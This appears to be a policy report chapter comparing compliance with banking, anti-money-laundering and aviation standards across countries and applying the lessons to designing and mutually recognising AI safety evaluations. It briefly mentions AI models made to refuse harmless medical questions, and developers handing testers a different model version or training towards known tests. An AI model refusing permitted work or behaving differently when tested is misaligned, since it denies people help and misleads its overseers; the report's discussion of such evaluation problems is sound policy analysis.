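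In *When Do Governments Implement Voluntary Codes and Standards?*, the political economist Andrew Walter (2004) expected governments to adopt a standard in form but neglect it in practice when real compliance is expensive for private companies and outsiders can hardly see whether it happens. Banks and their borrowers bear the expense immediately and lobby against it, while the benefit of a safer banking system comes later and is spread over everybody. If outsiders cannot see whether banks comply, a government can please foreign investors by adopting the standard and its banks by not enforcing it.

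Walter compared standards at opposite extremes of expense to companies and ease of checking. One requires governments to publish economic statistics on time. It costs companies almost nothing, and the IMF states publicly which countries meet it. By the end of 2003, eight of the ten main East Asian economies met it. None of the ten had fully adopted international accounting standards, which are expensive for companies and hard to check. This fits his theory, but the two standards also differ in other ways, and he judged for himself which standards were expensive or hard to check.

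For bank capital, he compared the official ratios with the A-to-E grades that the credit rating agency Moody's gave for banks' financial strength.

| Banks in | Average official capital ratio, early 2002 | Moody's average grade, March 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 27.4% | B |
| Indonesia | 19.3% | E |
| Hong Kong | 16.0% | C+ |
| Thailand | 13.1% | D- |
| Malaysia | 12.6% | D+ |
| United States | 12.4% | B |
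| South Korea | 10.8% | D- |
| Japan | 10.5% | D- |

Indonesian banks reported far more capital than American ones, and Moody's gave them its lowest grade. Moody's also considers factors such as profits, so the mismatch alone does not prove that the capital ratios were overstated, but Walter found how regulators had inflated them. Thailand let banks count a bad loan as sound again soon after renegotiating it, and let them set generously valued property against expected losses. In Japan, more than half of the major banks' core capital was tax relief that they hoped to claim against future profits.

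How strictly a bank classifies its loans can decide whether it meets the minimum capital ratio. Suppose a bank has 12 of capital and has lent 100, all of which counts in full. If it classes 2 of that lending as bad and writes off half of it, its capital falls to 11 and its ratio is 11/99, or 11.1%. If stricter rules class 10 as bad, it writes off 5 and its ratio is 7/95, or 7.4%, below the minimum.

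Singapore's regulator required DBS, a Singaporean group that owned Thai Danu Bank, to disclose the subsidiary's finances under Singapore's rules. Thai Danu's bad loans were about five times higher under those rules than under Thailand's, and the bank was technically insolvent, although it was solvent under Thai rules.

Thai Danu may have followed every Thai rule. It was the government that complied only in form, a pattern Walter calls *regulatory forbearance*, and a survey of whether Thai banks followed Thai law would have missed it. Walter thought forbearance was often the only practical choice, because strict rules would have forced governments to close or rescue much of the banking system.

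The IMF and the World Bank were supposed to expose such gaps, but governments could refuse an assessment or keep it private. By February 2004, only Hong Kong, Japan and South Korea had published one on banking. Walter doubted that the two institutions wanted to reveal much, since announcing that a country's banks lacked capital could start a bank run. Investors therefore had little evidence on which to punish noncompliance.

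Singapore and Hong Kong overcomplied, setting a minimum capital ratio of 12% to signal that they were serious. Walter argues that they could afford it because the Asian financial crisis had done their banks less damage. Wealth does not explain the difference, because Japan was also rich, and neither does regulatory independence, because Singapore's regulator was not independent. Walter's later book on Indonesia, Malaysia, South Korea and Thailand, *Governing finance*, adds family ownership of companies as a lasting reason for "mock" compliance. Family ownership is closer to what people mean by culture, though it affects compliance here by making disclosure more costly for owners who control both a bank and its borrowers.

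### Checking the rules instead of the banks

The Basel Committee began to assess its own members in 2012. Supervisors from other countries compare a member's regulations with the Basel text and publish a grade. The Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2025) describes the purpose as judging how complete and consistent the national rules are. China got the top grade, "compliant", in 2013. In 2014 the European Union got the second-lowest grade, "materially non-compliant", which the Committee has since renamed "partially non-compliant", according to a note on the Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2022).

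These grades measure the text of each country's rules, so China's higher grade does not show that Chinese banks were more scrupulous than German ones. The Basel Committee's *Basel III Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013) acknowledges in a footnote that country assessments look almost entirely at domestic rules, and leaves results at the banks to separate studies.

Those studies came closer to finding box-ticking. In one, the Committee asked 32 large banks to calculate the risk of the same imaginary loan portfolio, so any disagreement came from the banks' methods. For a bank with a true capital ratio of 10%, the most extreme methods would have moved the reported figure by about two percentage points in either direction.

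The country grades have had a mixed effect. Several members corrected their rules during their assessments, but the EU kept some of the departures that had earned it the low grade. The Committee cannot fine anyone, so the only penalty for a bad grade is embarrassment. The programme continues, and Crowdfund Insider's *Basel Committee Finds United Kingdom Largely Compliant with Net Stable Funding Ratio* (2025) reports that Britain received the second-highest grade on two standards. But even sound rules that banks follow can fail to achieve their purpose. Credit Suisse met its capital requirements in March 2023, days before the Swiss authorities arranged its sale to a rival to prevent its collapse.

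### Grading money-laundering controls on results

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets the international standards for combating money laundering. Its 40 Recommendations tell governments, for example, to make laundering a crime and to require banks to identify their customers and report suspicious payments. Experts from other governments visit each country and write a public evaluation. Until 2013 they mostly checked whether the required laws and institutions existed.

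In 2013 the FATF began grading countries on effectiveness as well as on their laws. Assessors judge how far a country achieves eleven outcomes, such as stopping criminals from hiding behind shell companies, and rate each as high, substantial, moderate or low. A country whose laws meet every FATF standard can therefore still get low ratings for effectiveness.

FATF (2022) summarised the results for the first 120 countries. On average, 76% of the grades for laws were satisfactory, up from 36% in 2012, but only 21% of those for effectiveness. (The summary also describes the 76% as a share of countries, but its chart presents it as an average of ratings.)

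| | Satisfactory grades for laws | Satisfactory grades for effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| FATF members, mostly large economies | 85% | 43% |
| Members of its regional bodies only | 73% | 14% |
| All 120 countries | 76% | 21% |

The gap between passing laws and applying them was clearest in the requirement to know who really owns a company. Adequate laws existed in 52% of the countries, but only 9% applied them effectively. The FATF concluded that many countries still took a "tick box" approach to passing laws.

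Part of the gap comes from how it is measured. When a country improves its laws after an evaluation, the FATF raises its grade for those laws, but the effectiveness figures come from the original visits. On the Recommendation about assessing risk, for example, the share of satisfactory grades rose from about half at the visit to 75% after follow-up. Countries may have become more effective in the same period without any change in the effectiveness figures.

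Some countries also prepared for the assessors. In a sample of 59 evaluations, nearly two-thirds of the countries had finished their latest national risk assessment within a year of the visit, and for more than half of them it was their first. Risk assessments that recent can hardly have influenced what police and banks did.

The FATF grades do not divide countries neatly by culture. The two groups differ by 12 percentage points on laws and 29 on effectiveness, which would fit a difference in habits, but richer countries also have more investigators. 97% of the 120 countries were rated low or moderate on how well banks, lawyers and other private businesses prevent laundering, a failure too widespread for national culture to explain. Denmark is one of Falkner's "law observance" countries, yet between 2007 and 2015 the Estonian branch of its largest bank, Danske, handled about €200 billion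 for foreign customers, much of it suspicious.

### The blacklist and the customers whom banks dropped

The FATF may put a country that does badly on one of its public lists to warn banks in other countries. Since the change in method, a country can come under review for poor results alone, for example if it scores low on six of the eleven outcomes. To get off a list, it must carry out nearly all of an agreed plan. By 2022 the FATF had publicly named more than 80 countries, and over 60 of them had made the changes and left the lists.

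In a 2021 IMF working paper, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that listing reduced capital flows into a country by an average of 7.6% of its GDP. Earlier research on bank flows by Olga Balakina and colleagues had found no general effect, so the size of the penalty is uncertain. Fear of it does seem to change laws. Julia Morse found that listed countries criminalized terrorist financing sooner than others, though passing a law is the easiest part of meeting the standard.

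The benefit is even less certain. Nobody knows how much money criminals launder, so an assessor who rates a country "substantially effective" is judging its institutions and cases rather than measuring a fall in crime. Halliday, Levi and Reuter (2020) treat the survival of the whole system as a puzzle in *Why Do Transnational Legal Orders Persist?*

Banks began to do more than the standard required. In 2012 the British bank HSBC agreed to pay American authorities $1.9 billion over failures that had let Mexican drug cartels launder money. Other banks then closed the accounts of whole groups of customers that looked risky, such as money-transfer firms, charities working in war zones and banks in small poor countries, a practice that became known as *de-risking*. In 2013 Barclays moved to close the accounts of firms that Somalis in Britain used to send money to their families, and one firm,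 Dahabshiil, won a court order delaying the closure.

Suppose a bank earns $50,000 a year from a money-transfer firm, and there is one chance in 10,000 each year that the firm will involve it in a scandal that costs $1 billion. The expected loss is $100,000 a year, so the bank closes the account, although the firm is almost certainly honest. The bank bears none of the harm when families lose a cheap way to receive money, or when transfers move to cash couriers, whom no one monitors.

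The FATF said in 2014 that it had never asked banks to cut off entire classes of customer, and that they should weigh risks case by case. Banks kept doing so because the statement did not reduce any fines. The FATF took more than ten years to address this overcompliance in the standard itself. In February 2025 it agreed to change the standard to support "financial inclusion", according to *About the FATF*, a summary by the law firm Nyman Gibson Miralis.

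### Airlines and published audits

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets safety standards that governments apply to their own airlines, airports and pilots, and since 1999 it has audited those governments. Its auditors, most of them on loan from national authorities, ask a standard list of questions (790 in the 2020 edition). A country fails any question for which it can't produce evidence, and its score is the percentage of applicable questions it passes.

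According to ICAO's *The Status of Safety Oversight* (2006), the average country lacked 32.6% of an effective safety oversight system at its first audit. Among the 162 countries that auditors visited again, the figure fell to 17.5%. At that stage, ICAO sent summaries of the results to every government but not to the public. The treaty behind ICAO lets other governments refuse a country's aircraft and pilot certificates if it does not meet the minimum standards.

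At a conference in Montreal in March 2006, ICAO decided to publish the results. FlightGlobal (2006) reported that six African states, Panama and Cuba argued for secrecy because they feared for their airlines and tourism. ICAO's president then offered a two-year grace period. Within half an hour the objectors had changed sides, and many asked for help making improvements. The World Bank and the European Commission replied that they would support only countries that agreed to disclosure. By the end of the conference, about 70 states had consented, and ICAO promised to list those that missed the March 2008 deadline (ICAO, *Directors General of Civil Aviation Agree on Greater Transparency*, 2006).

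*Evolution from voluntary assessment to mandatory audits* describes ICAO's view that countries fixed problems faster when audit results were more open. The audit scores cannot prove this, because ICAO widened the audits in 2005, which makes earlier and later scores hard to compare, and because nearly all countries moved to disclosure together, which leaves no comparison group whose results stayed secret.

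The average score has risen slowly since then, from 62.5% in 2014 to 68.7% in 2024 for the 159 countries in ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*. Regional averages show the same split between law and practice as the FATF's grades.

| Region, 2024 | Aviation law | Resolving known safety problems |
|---|---|---|
| Europe and North Atlantic | 85% | 70% |
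| Middle East | 84% | 61% |
| Western and Central Africa | 83% | 36% |
| South America | 78% | 64% |
| North and Central America, Caribbean | 75% | 57% |
| Eastern and Southern Africa | 74% | 38% |
| Asia and Pacific | 69% | 57% |

Western and Central Africa has better aviation laws on average than Asia and the Pacific, but is much worse at dealing with problems its inspectors already know about. ICAO attributes such weaknesses largely to a lack of qualified staff and money. Its audit cannot distinguish between a government that doesn't care about these problems and one that has too few inspectors to deal with them.

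Repeat audits were less encouraging than the averages. Over the ten years, 50 repeat audits produced a higher score than the one before and 39 a lower one, for an average gain of 4.9 points. From 2022 to 2024, according to ICAO (2025), 25 scores rose by an average of 11.2 points and 17 fell by an average of 17.0, for an overall average loss of about 0.2 points. ICAO chooses whom to audit partly by risk, so these may have been countries already in trouble, but the falls suggest that a good audit result doesn't last unless somebody keeps paying for inspectors.

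Thailand's experience with aviation safety is better evidence that exposure matters. In June 2015 ICAO publicly gave Thailand a "significant safety concern", its most serious warning, because the authorities had not properly certified airlines. Japan, South Korea and China restricted new flights by Thai carriers. The Thai government replaced its aviation regulator with a new agency, which rechecked the airlines, and ICAO lifted the warning in October 2017. Thai bank regulators had quietly gone easy on their banks after 1997, and national habits had presumably not changed much since then. But this time outsiders could see the failure, and other countries could make it expensive within weeks.

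The number of lives the audits have saved is harder to estimate. Fatal accidents have fallen since 1999 despite far more flights, but ICAO itself also credits better technology and other measures.

### National culture in the cockpit

Aviation is also where researchers have argued longest about whether national culture causes accidents. The usual concern is that a junior pilot from a hierarchical society may not dare to correct a captain. In a survey published in 2000, Ashleigh Merritt questioned more than 9,000 airline pilots in 19 countries and found the same national differences in power distance and individualism that Hofstede had. Pilots are a better test of national differences than most groups because they have similar training, aircraft and rules everywhere. But she measured what they said about authority, not how they flew.

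The best-known case is Korean Air, whose Flight 801 hit a hill in Guam in 1997, killing 228 people. American investigators blamed the captain's handling of the approach and the other two crew members' failure to check and challenge him. In his 2008 book *Outliers*, the journalist Malcolm Gladwell attributed the airline's safety record to Korean deference towards superiors. A Korean-American blogger objected in 2013 that Gladwell had quoted the cockpit recording selectively, and that people rarely look for a cultural cause when an American or French crew makes a similar mistake. The investigators had also listed causes unrelated to deference, including the captain's fatigue, poor training and a ground-based altitude warning system that American officials had deliberately limited.

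After another fatal crash in 1999, the airline's partners suspended joint flights, and the airline hired an American manager to reform its training. It then went more than two decades without a fatal crash, and most of its pilots were Korean. Either the cultural habit was not the main cause, or training and the threat of losing business could overcome it within a few years.

Wen-Chin Li, Don Harris and Aurora Chen compared reports of accidents in Taiwan, India and the United States and reported in 2007 that the differences were mostly in how organisations managed safety, rather than in what the crew did. However, an investigator's own culture may influence which causes get into a report.

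### How outsiders noticed, and why AI is harder

In all three fields, people found box-ticking by checking against a source that the government under review did not control. For Thai Danu Bank that source was Singapore's rules, and for the Basel Committee it was the common portfolio. ICAO could not visit seven countries in its first round of audits, but its inspectors met crews from some of them while auditing other countries. Some crew members suggested that their licences had been issued by post, through a mailbox in a third country.

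Finding a problem changed little unless the organization that found it was free to announce it and others could act on it. The IMF had reason to keep quiet about weak banks, but ICAO could warn every government about Thailand's airlines, and those governments could bar the airlines from their airspace.

AI has so few leading developers that a regulator could inspect them all, which no bank or aviation authority could do worldwide. But for the same reason, publishing even a national average may reveal a company's commercial secrets. Independent assessors are also scarce. ICAO draws the 114 qualified auditors on its roster from governments, whereas many of the people able to test advanced AI models work for the companies that make them.

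The older evaluation cycles are also too slow for AI. Eight years after the FATF changed its method, assessors had evaluated 120 of 205 jurisdictions. An AI developer may replace its best model several times in one year, so a grade on that schedule would describe products no longer in use.

Secrecy may be the hardest difference between banking and AI to overcome. Singapore could recalculate Thai Danu's bad loans because the loans were in the bank's books. An inspector needs the model itself, and sometimes a version without its safeguards, to repeat a developer's safety tests in full. Developers have a legitimate reason to give very few people access to that version, since the same safety rules require them to protect it from theft.

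## Designing AI safety standards that work across compliance cultures

A regulator can rarely tell in advance whether a foreign company will do the required work, pad it, fake it or avoid it, and the company's nationality is a poor guide. An international AI standard therefore has to cope with all of these responses. Governments can write one set of rules for everybody, or keep their own rules and connect them. Under *interoperability*, meeting one country's AI rules counts, wholly or partly, as meeting another's. Under *mutual recognition*, one authority agrees to accept another's tests or certificates. Both save a company from proving the same thing several times, but both can also lead one country to rely on another's careless checks.

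### What the existing instruments check

| Instrument | Who checks | What they check | If the company falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | A private certifier that the company hires | How the company manages AI, within a scope it chooses | It can lose the certificate |
| European harmonised standards | Mostly the provider itself | Whether a high-risk AI system and its maker follow the standard | Authorities no longer presume that the system conforms to the AI Act |
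| Mappings between national frameworks | Nobody | Which clauses correspond | Nothing |
| G7 Hiroshima reporting framework | Nobody | Companies' own answers, which the OECD publishes | Possible embarrassment |
| Joint testing by national AI institutes | Government scientists | How a model behaves in shared tests | Nothing automatic |

Only in joint testing does somebody other than the developer have to run the model.

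ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in December 2023, is a standard for managing AI. A company seeking certification decides which activities to include, assesses their risks, and chooses controls from a list, explaining why it leaves any out. A certifier audits the arrangements and returns every year. The certificate that AWS announced in November 2024 covers four named services, including Bedrock, which gives customers access to models from several developers. A follow-up audit a year later had no findings. Customers can infer from the certificate that AWS runs an orderly process for those services, but they cannot infer how any of the models behaves.

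Nobody can yet compare countries by their ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) gives worldwide totals for 16 management standards, including 1.47 million certificates for ISO 9001, but omits ISO/IEC 42001. Announcements suggest that the certificate was spreading to many countries, with few holders in each. The British certifier BSI has certified Saudi Arabia's national standards body. Grant Thornton Austria's *Verantwortungsvolle KI* (2026) calls the accounting firm a pioneer in its country, and Snode Technologies' *Snode achieves ISO/IEC 42001 certification for responsible AI governance* (2026) places the company among the first in South Africa. Common requirements for certifiers arrived only in 2025, with ISO/IEC 42006, according to AI Governance Handbook's *International Standards (ISO/IEC)*.

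Auditing only a company's management can fail badly, as a breast implant scandal shows. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland approved the quality system of the French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse, allowing it to sell throughout the EU. The company filled implants with cheap industrial silicone and hid the evidence before the certifier's announced visits. French inspectors found the evidence in 2010. The EU's highest court held in 2017 that certifiers had no general duty to make unannounced visits or examine the implants themselves, but EU law now requires unannounced visits.

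European harmonised standards carry more legal weight than an ISO certificate, because following them earns a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. For most listed high-risk uses, the provider assesses its own system. Makers of biometric systems normally need an outside body to do the assessment, but can do it themselves if they have applied harmonised standards in full. The European Commission's research centre argued in 2024 that existing international standards were a poor fit for the Act, because they focus on risks to the organisation rather than to the people the AI affects.

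Mappings set two countries' frameworks side by side. NIST, the American standards agency, has published mappings, which it calls "crosswalks", between its voluntary risk framework and Singapore's testing framework (2023) and Japan's guidelines for business (2024). They save lawyers' time, but two clauses can have matching wording and still require different amounts of work. Even within one legal system, a mapping often supports only partial recognition. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, summarises an analysis by Lena-Maria Böswald, who argues that a provider's AI Act documents can feed into the separate risk assessment that EU law requires of large online platforms, but cannot replace it.

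The Hiroshima framework, which the OECD opened in February 2025, is a questionnaire about how a company finds and manages risks, secures its models and marks AI-generated content. The OECD's first analysis, in September 2025, covered 20 organisations. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Japanese companies had submitted reports. The answers are easier to compare than policies that each company organises in its own way, but the OECD does not verify them.

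National AI institutes are government bodies that test advanced models. In late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 and found that small differences in method could change the results. A 2025 exercise in ten languages found that safeguards were somewhat weaker outside English and that people had to check the automated graders. Both exercises were meant to improve testing methods and did not certify any model. They show that two honest laboratories may disagree, and anyone planning mutual recognition has to allow for that.

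### The Paris Call and the proposed international bodies

On 9 November 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The version in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments, including Britain, France, Canada and Japan, and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026). The French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth.

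Signatories to the declaration commit to independent evaluation and to standards that national authorities have "established or recognized". The word "recognized" leaves room for one country to accept another's standards. The commitments for developers are weaker. Developers will support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with "existing practices and arrangements". A company could therefore keep its current evaluators on the same terms and say that it had honoured the declaration. A box-ticking company would do that, an overcomplying one might invite more evaluators than are useful, and one with something to hide would say that outside testing was inappropriate.

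Other parts are firmer. Developers promise mechanisms to shut down models in their control, including during training and internal use, stages the AI Act largely exempts. The signatories agree to publish non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format and to create a shared public repository, which would make results easier to compare. But they do not set common limits on risk, and the official texts differ. The French and Dutch versions list "verification" among the areas that need immediate results, while the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) leaves it out.

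In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, September 2026), leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give qualified evaluators enough access. They also asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. A UN summit on AI safety in Barbados heeded this call in November, according to the Finnish minister quoted in Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* (2026). The US government opposes international regulation, but Uuk reports that the EU hopes the Democrats' midterm victory will make agreement more likely.

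Canada proposes a Technology Stability Board, which its AI minister, Evan Solomon, said would evaluate models before release and Prime Minister Mark Carney compared to the Financial Stability Board (The Canadian Press, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, 2026). The Financial Stability Board coordinates financial regulators and reviews how its members carry out their promises, but it does not examine individual banks. A similar body for AI could expose a government that was going easy on its developers. Testing models is a different job. It would require engineers, secure computers and access to unreleased models, and the countries where the developers are based would have to allow it. In early December, Solomon was still pressing for the board to be set up quickly (Karadeglija, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*, 2026).

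Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested a national alternative. According to The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis wants a Wall Street-style referee for AI*, he wants an American body, funded mostly by the developers and run by a board with many independent experts, to test the most powerful models. It would be modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded body that regulates American stockbrokers under government oversight. A 2024 Carnegie Endowment paper predicted that the world would end up with several overlapping institutions rather than one, and the current mix of declarations, institutes and proposals fits that prediction.

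### Detailed procedures or stated outcomes

A standard can set out steps for a company to take or results for it to achieve. A box-ticking company can follow detailed steps without thinking, and it can respond to specified results with general statements. In the privacy research, vague duties were associated with strong practice only where someone was likely to notice failures.

Standards that require vaguely defined outcomes also encourage overcompliance. A nervous developer may make its model refuse harmless medical questions. Standards should therefore test for unnecessary refusals, as China's filing rules do. A company that wants to evade a standard will redesign its product to fall outside a detailed rule or dispute what a required outcome means.

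A standard could combine the two approaches by prescribing how testers measure and record a risk, in enough detail for another laboratory to repeat the work, while leaving the developer free to choose how to reduce that risk. Also requiring developers to report dangers that the listed tests miss would make it harder for them to pass every test while ignoring a known fault. The trade-off that Wijen described would remain, because developers will still train their models towards the prescribed tests. Testers would have to keep some questions secret and replace them often.

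### Who does the checking

Self-declaration costs little, and companies that already want to comply will do it well, but others can make false claims. Under Safe Harbor, an arrangement from 2000, American companies certified that they followed European privacy principles. In 2008 the consultancy Galexia found more than 200 companies that falsely claimed to belong. Anyone could expose these claims by checking the membership list, but a false statement about a model's test results is much harder to detect from outside.

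Third-party audits help only if auditors can report bad news without risking their income. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories hired and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution for the state regulator, and these auditors reported many readings just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment that changed this arrangement for a randomly chosen half of the factories. They assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund, and had independent technicians repeat some of the measurements. Auditors working under the new arrangement were 80% less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

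Everyone in the Gujarat experiment worked under the same national culture and pollution limits, yet changing who chose and paid the auditors was enough to change what they reported and what the factories did. The lesson should carry over to AI, though less neatly, because AI test results are harder to check. A technician can measure smoke again the same day, but a laboratory needs expensive access to repeat a test on an unreleased model. Hassabis's proposal includes part of the Gujarat design. If all developers paid into one fund, no single company could threaten to take its business elsewhere, but the industry as a whole could still press for easy tests.

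Government testing avoids paying auditors this way, but it needs enough staff. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 staff in the European unit that evaluates models, and the New York Times put the AI Office's safety unit at about 40 people in September. A team that size could examine a few advanced models closely but would have to leave the rest to auditors and occasional spot checks.

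Box-ticking companies will do real tests only when they expect someone to repeat them, and will shop for a lenient auditor if the rules let them. Assigning auditors at random addresses the shopping. Overcomplying companies will hire several auditors, whose reports may crowd out the most important one, so a limit on what companies must submit helps. Evading companies will give testers a different version from the one they sell, much as Volkswagen programmed its cars to behave differently during emissions tests. Unannounced tests of the version on sale address this.

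### What to publish

Publishing safety findings lets customers, journalists and foreign governments punish a failure that the home regulator would rather ignore. But it also gives a company a reason not to look for problems, as New York's law on hiring tools may have done.

In aviation, ICAO publishes its audits of governments, while pilots in the United States can report near misses confidentially to a system that NASA has run since 1976. NASA removes the names before sharing the reports, and pilots who report an unintentional breach within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. The system has collected well over a million reports. Airlines learn from them about hazards that no inspector saw, though the number of reports does not measure how safe flying is.

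An AI standard could likewise keep reports of near misses confidential but publish test results in a common format, along with the names of testers and any refusal to cooperate. Box-ticking companies would find it harder to publish vague summaries, because readers could compare them with those of other companies. Overcomplying companies would flood the confidential channel with trivial incidents unless the rules clearly defined which incidents to report. Evading companies would label embarrassing results as sensitive, so a regulator has to see them in full and decide what may stay secret.

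### Fines, market access and reputation

Losing access to a market can cost a company more than a fine. A developer with an annual turnover of €1 billion, 30% of it in the EU, would face a maximum fine of €30 million for breaching the rules on general-purpose models, while a three-month ban on EU sales would cost it about €75 million in revenue. A developer that gives its model's weights away and sells nothing in Europe would lose no revenue from the ban, and the authorities might struggle to collect a fine.

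Reputational pressure works on companies that need banks, hospitals or governments to trust them. It probably has little effect on a company whose customers want a model with few restrictions. International bodies usually have no other sanction of their own and, like ICAO, depend on governments to act on their warnings.

A box-ticking company will improve its documents after a public reprimand, but it will improve its testing only if the reprimand names a failed test. Harsher penalties can do harm when a company already overcomplies, as when banks dropped whole groups of honest customers after fines for money laundering. The regulator should tell such a company clearly what will satisfy it, and perhaps grant immunity for mistakes the company reports itself. An evading company will compare the penalty with the value of the market. Barring it from the market works if its customers are there,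 and criminal liability for executives may matter more if they live where they can be prosecuted. Most of these predictions are drawn from other industries.

### A test in country A, accepted in country B

Suppose a developer makes a chatbot in country A. A laboratory there sends the chatbot 100 requests for help with a cyberattack, all in A's main language, and the chatbot helps with two. The limit is 5%, so the laboratory issues a certificate. Country B has agreed to accept A's certificates.

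| What B must be able to check | What can go wrong if B looks only at the certificate |
|---|---|
| Which version the laboratory tested, with which safeguards, and what Hazel has changed since | People in B use a newer model, or one without the filter that blocked most of the requests |
| The questions, their languages, the number of attempts and the scoring | The test fits A's users but not B's |
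| The raw records, including abandoned runs, and the means to repeat some of them | Hazel had the test rerun until the model passed |
| Who chose and paid the laboratory, and how much access it had | The laboratory depends on Hazel's fees and saw only what Hazel showed it |
| Whether A's authority inspects its laboratories and has ever withdrawn a certificate | B inherits A's leniency without knowing |
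| Reports of later incidents, with the right to suspend acceptance | B has to go on accepting a model that has already failed elsewhere |

The certificate in the example can mislead even if everyone was honest. If the chatbot helps with 12% of such requests in B's main language, in which four-fifths of B's users write, the rate in B is 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 12% = 10%, twice the limit. If each attempt independently succeeds 2% of the time, an attacker who tries 50 times has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Two failures in 100 requests are also statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%, so the model may not meet the limit even in A.

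Lenient laboratories are a further problem because developers can choose where to have their models tested. Suppose 100 models need certificates, and ten are unsafe. Both laboratories in country A pass every safe model, but the strict one passes one unsafe model in ten and the lax one passes eight in ten. If the safe models split evenly and the developers of all ten unsafe ones pick the lax laboratory, that laboratory will certify 45 safe models and eight unsafe ones. About 15% of its certificates will be wrong, and those will look the same as the rest. If country B retests ten of the 53 at random, with a test that never misses, it has an 84% chance of finding at least one unsafe model. B can then stop accepting that laboratory's work without rejecting everything from A.

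Because there are only a handful of advanced developers, B would do better to partly retest each one than to rely on a random sample. It could repeat the questions most likely to get different answers in B, such as those in its own languages, and accept the existing results for the rest.

Foreign regulators relied too much on the American certification of the Boeing 737 MAX. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the aircraft in 2017 after leaving much of the safety assessment to Boeing's staff, and other countries largely accepted the result. Two crashes killed 346 people. An international panel found in 2019 that the FAA had not fully understood the flight-control software involved in both crashes. European regulators did their own review and test flights before letting the aircraft return to service.

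Medicines offer a better model. The EU and the United States agreed in 1998 to accept each other's inspections of drug factories, but that part of the agreement never took effect. Under a revised agreement in 2017, the American drug regulator assessed each European country's inspectors separately. It accepted eight countries at first and the last of the 28 in July 2019, and each side kept the right to inspect a factory itself. Full acceptance took two decades, even though drug inspections had long-established methods. AI testing has no such methods yet, so any agreement in the near future would probably have to cover single tests rather than whole certificates.

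### One text or equivalent national rules

The main argument for a uniform text is that it stops governments from competing for developers by offering weaker rules. If country B must accept whatever country A counts as safe, a developer can move its legal seat to A and sell in both. A uniform text also removes the excuse that duties in different countries conflict, as the French and American rules on whistleblower hotlines did.

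In his 1995 book *Trading Up*, David Vogel showed that large, strict markets can raise standards elsewhere, because exporters that already meet the strict rule prefer to apply it everywhere and may lobby for it at home. California's car emissions rules spread this way. This effect is weaker for AI, since a developer can change a chatbot's safeguards for one country far more cheaply than a carmaker can change an engine. It is stronger for duties that apply during training, because few developers would train a separate model for each market.

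Uniform rules are also cheaper. If a full evaluation costs €2 million and each country's filing costs €200,000, a developer pays €11 million when five countries each require their own evaluation, but €3 million when they share one. Small companies save the most relative to their size.

However, this saving makes faults easier to miss. If a single shared evaluation would find a hidden fault 70% of the time, five independent evaluations of the same quality would find it 99.8% of the time. Adding one partial retest to the shared evaluation could bring the rate close to 91%, if the retest were equally likely to find the fault and its errors were unrelated to the first evaluation's. Real evaluators use similar methods and miss similar things, so the true gain from repetition is smaller, but it is still a reason for countries not to rely on a single laboratory.

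Evidence from other areas of law supports local adaptation. The same legal text produced different results across Europe's securities markets, and countries that never adapted the laws they borrowed tended to have weaker legal institutions. A standard may assume works councils, active courts or well-staffed inspectorates that a country lacks. Local testers also know which languages, scams and political tensions matter there. Letting each country use the institutions its companies already take seriously may produce more real compliance.

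When governments adapt a common standard to local conditions, they tend to change the parts that cost their companies money. Thai regulators after 1997 could have described their treatment of bad loans as such an adjustment. A country that departs from the common text should therefore have to show, in tests that others can repeat, that its version gives the same result. A finding of equivalence can also be challenged later. The EU's highest court struck down Safe Harbor in 2015 and its replacement in 2020, mainly because of American surveillance, and companies that had relied on them had to find another legal basis for sending data to the United States.

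If every country adopted the same text, box-ticking companies would buy one template for all of them, and companies that evade rules would settle where enforcement was weakest. If countries instead recognized each other's rules as equivalent, both kinds of company would look for the easiest certificate that other countries accept. Companies that overcomply would gain most from a single text, because they now tend to apply every country's demands at once.

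Gunther Teubner's distinction between rules loosely and closely tied to national institutions suggests which parts of an AI safety standard countries could share. Definitions of a serious incident, identifiers for model versions, test methods and the format of results have few such ties, so every country could use the same text. Who inspects, how employees can raise concerns, and how courts punish a breach depend on national institutions, so each government could settle them separately. Inspectors from other countries would still need to see the results, since a government that controls both the inspection and the evidence about it can hide its own failure to enforce.
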